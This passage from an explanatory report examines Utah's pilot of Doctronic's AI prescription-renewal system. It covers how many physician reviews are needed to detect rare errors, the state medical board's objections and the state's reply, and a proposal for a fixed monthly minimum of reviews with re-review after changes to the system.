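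| Two | 1,000 | 0.3% | 83 hours |
| Three, one month | 50 | 6% | 4 hours |
| Three, one year | 600 | 0.5% | 50 hours |

The first two phases are large enough to rule out a system that often makes dangerous mistakes, but they can't show that such mistakes are rarer than 1 in 1,000. A system used for 100,000 renewals a year could pass phase two without a dangerous mistake and still make as many as 300 a year.

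In phase three, the 50 reviews done each month have a 40% chance of including an error that affects 1 renewal in 100. For an error that affects 1 in 1,000, the chance is 5%. With 1,000 renewals a month, the rarer error would happen about once a month, and the reviewer would need 14 months to have an even chance of seeing one. By then about 14 patients would have received a faulty renewal. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the error.

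The timing of reviews matters as well as the number of reviews. If a physician finds a mistake the day after the AI issues a renewal, someone can call the patient before they have taken many doses. With a monthly review, the patient may already have finished a 30-day supply.

Another Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, checks its results faster. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions daily for a stage of 500 patients, and then check a sample every week. If physicians found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3% based on the first stage and 0.6% based on the second. These limits are looser than Doctronic's, which is reasonable for a treatment applied to the skin but would not be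 for a blood thinner.

### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. The board also argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

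The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They cited the company's monthly reports and the state's power to change or cancel the pilot, and invited the board to examine the data with them.

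That reply addresses the case for immediate suspension, but not the concern about what happens once physicians stop approving each renewal. The American College of Physicians focuses on that later stage in a joint letter to the board's chair, which warns that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently across real patient populations. It adds that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication of the medicine.

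The state's best counterargument is that ordinary renewals are often less thorough than doctors' objections imply. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can already give limited refills based on dispensing records. It also cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Easier renewals might prevent some of these deaths, but the pilot has not yet been shown to do so.

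In the same memorandum, the office agreed with critics that missing test results matter most in long-term illness, and that neither a dispensing record nor one conversation with an AI reliably supplies them. It decided to encourage access to health records without requiring it, because a strict requirement could shut out patients who have no regular doctor. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding checks for several other drugs. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban, for instance, would need a physician visit at about day 90, reviews twice a year after that, and current laboratory results on file.

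Neither side has measured how often ordinary renewals are wrong. An audit could do this by having independent physicians check a mix of AI renewals and ordinary clinic renewals against the full medical record, without knowing which were which. This would be a fairer test of the pilot than measuring the AI's agreement with Doctronic's physicians.

As a result of the dispute, the state and the board formed a working group, and flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, were taken off the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy confirms the removals in its FAQ. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and according to the FAQ, any continuation requires a decision by the office.

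### How far to reduce review

The argument for tapering review is that specialists' hours are needed more for newer or riskier tools than for reading every output of a tool that has passed several audits. Reduced review can still catch a large fault. If the British Columbia registry cut its monthly portion from 126 reports to 40, with an alarm at four errors, it would save about 17 hours a year and still have an 87% chance of catching a rise in the error rate from 2% to 15% in a given month. But its monthly chance of catching a doubling to 4% would fall to 7%, from 24% with the full portion and an alarm at seven.

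The case for a permanent minimum is that past reviews can't reveal future changes. In Doctronic's early results, physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations too cautious, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That might be a sensible improvement, but the agreement rate from phase one would no longer describe the system in use. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The agreement's three-phase schedule has no rule for returning to an earlier phase after such a change.

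A permanent minimum seems right for any tool that affects patient care, but it should be a number of reviews rather than a percentage of outputs. How much reviewers can learn from a random sample depends almost entirely on its size, not on the share of outputs it covers. At 200 renewals a month, 5% is 10 reviews, which have a 10% chance of including an error that occurs in 1 of every 100 renewals. At 20,000 renewals a month, 5% is 1,000 reviews, which would take 83 hours and may be more than is needed to estimate the overall error rate.

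For a system like Doctronic's, a reasonable minimum would be to review 100 randomly chosen renewals a month, which would take about 100 physician hours a year. This would give a 95% chance of sampling at least one case of an error that occurs in 1 in 100 renewals within three months, and a 70% chance for an error that occurs in 1 in 1,000 within a year. Drugs that can cause serious harm would need their own minimum, because a random sample of all renewals would contain few of them. After any change to the AI's approval rules, physicians should go back to approving renewals of the affected drugs before release until the new version has passed the same test as the old one.
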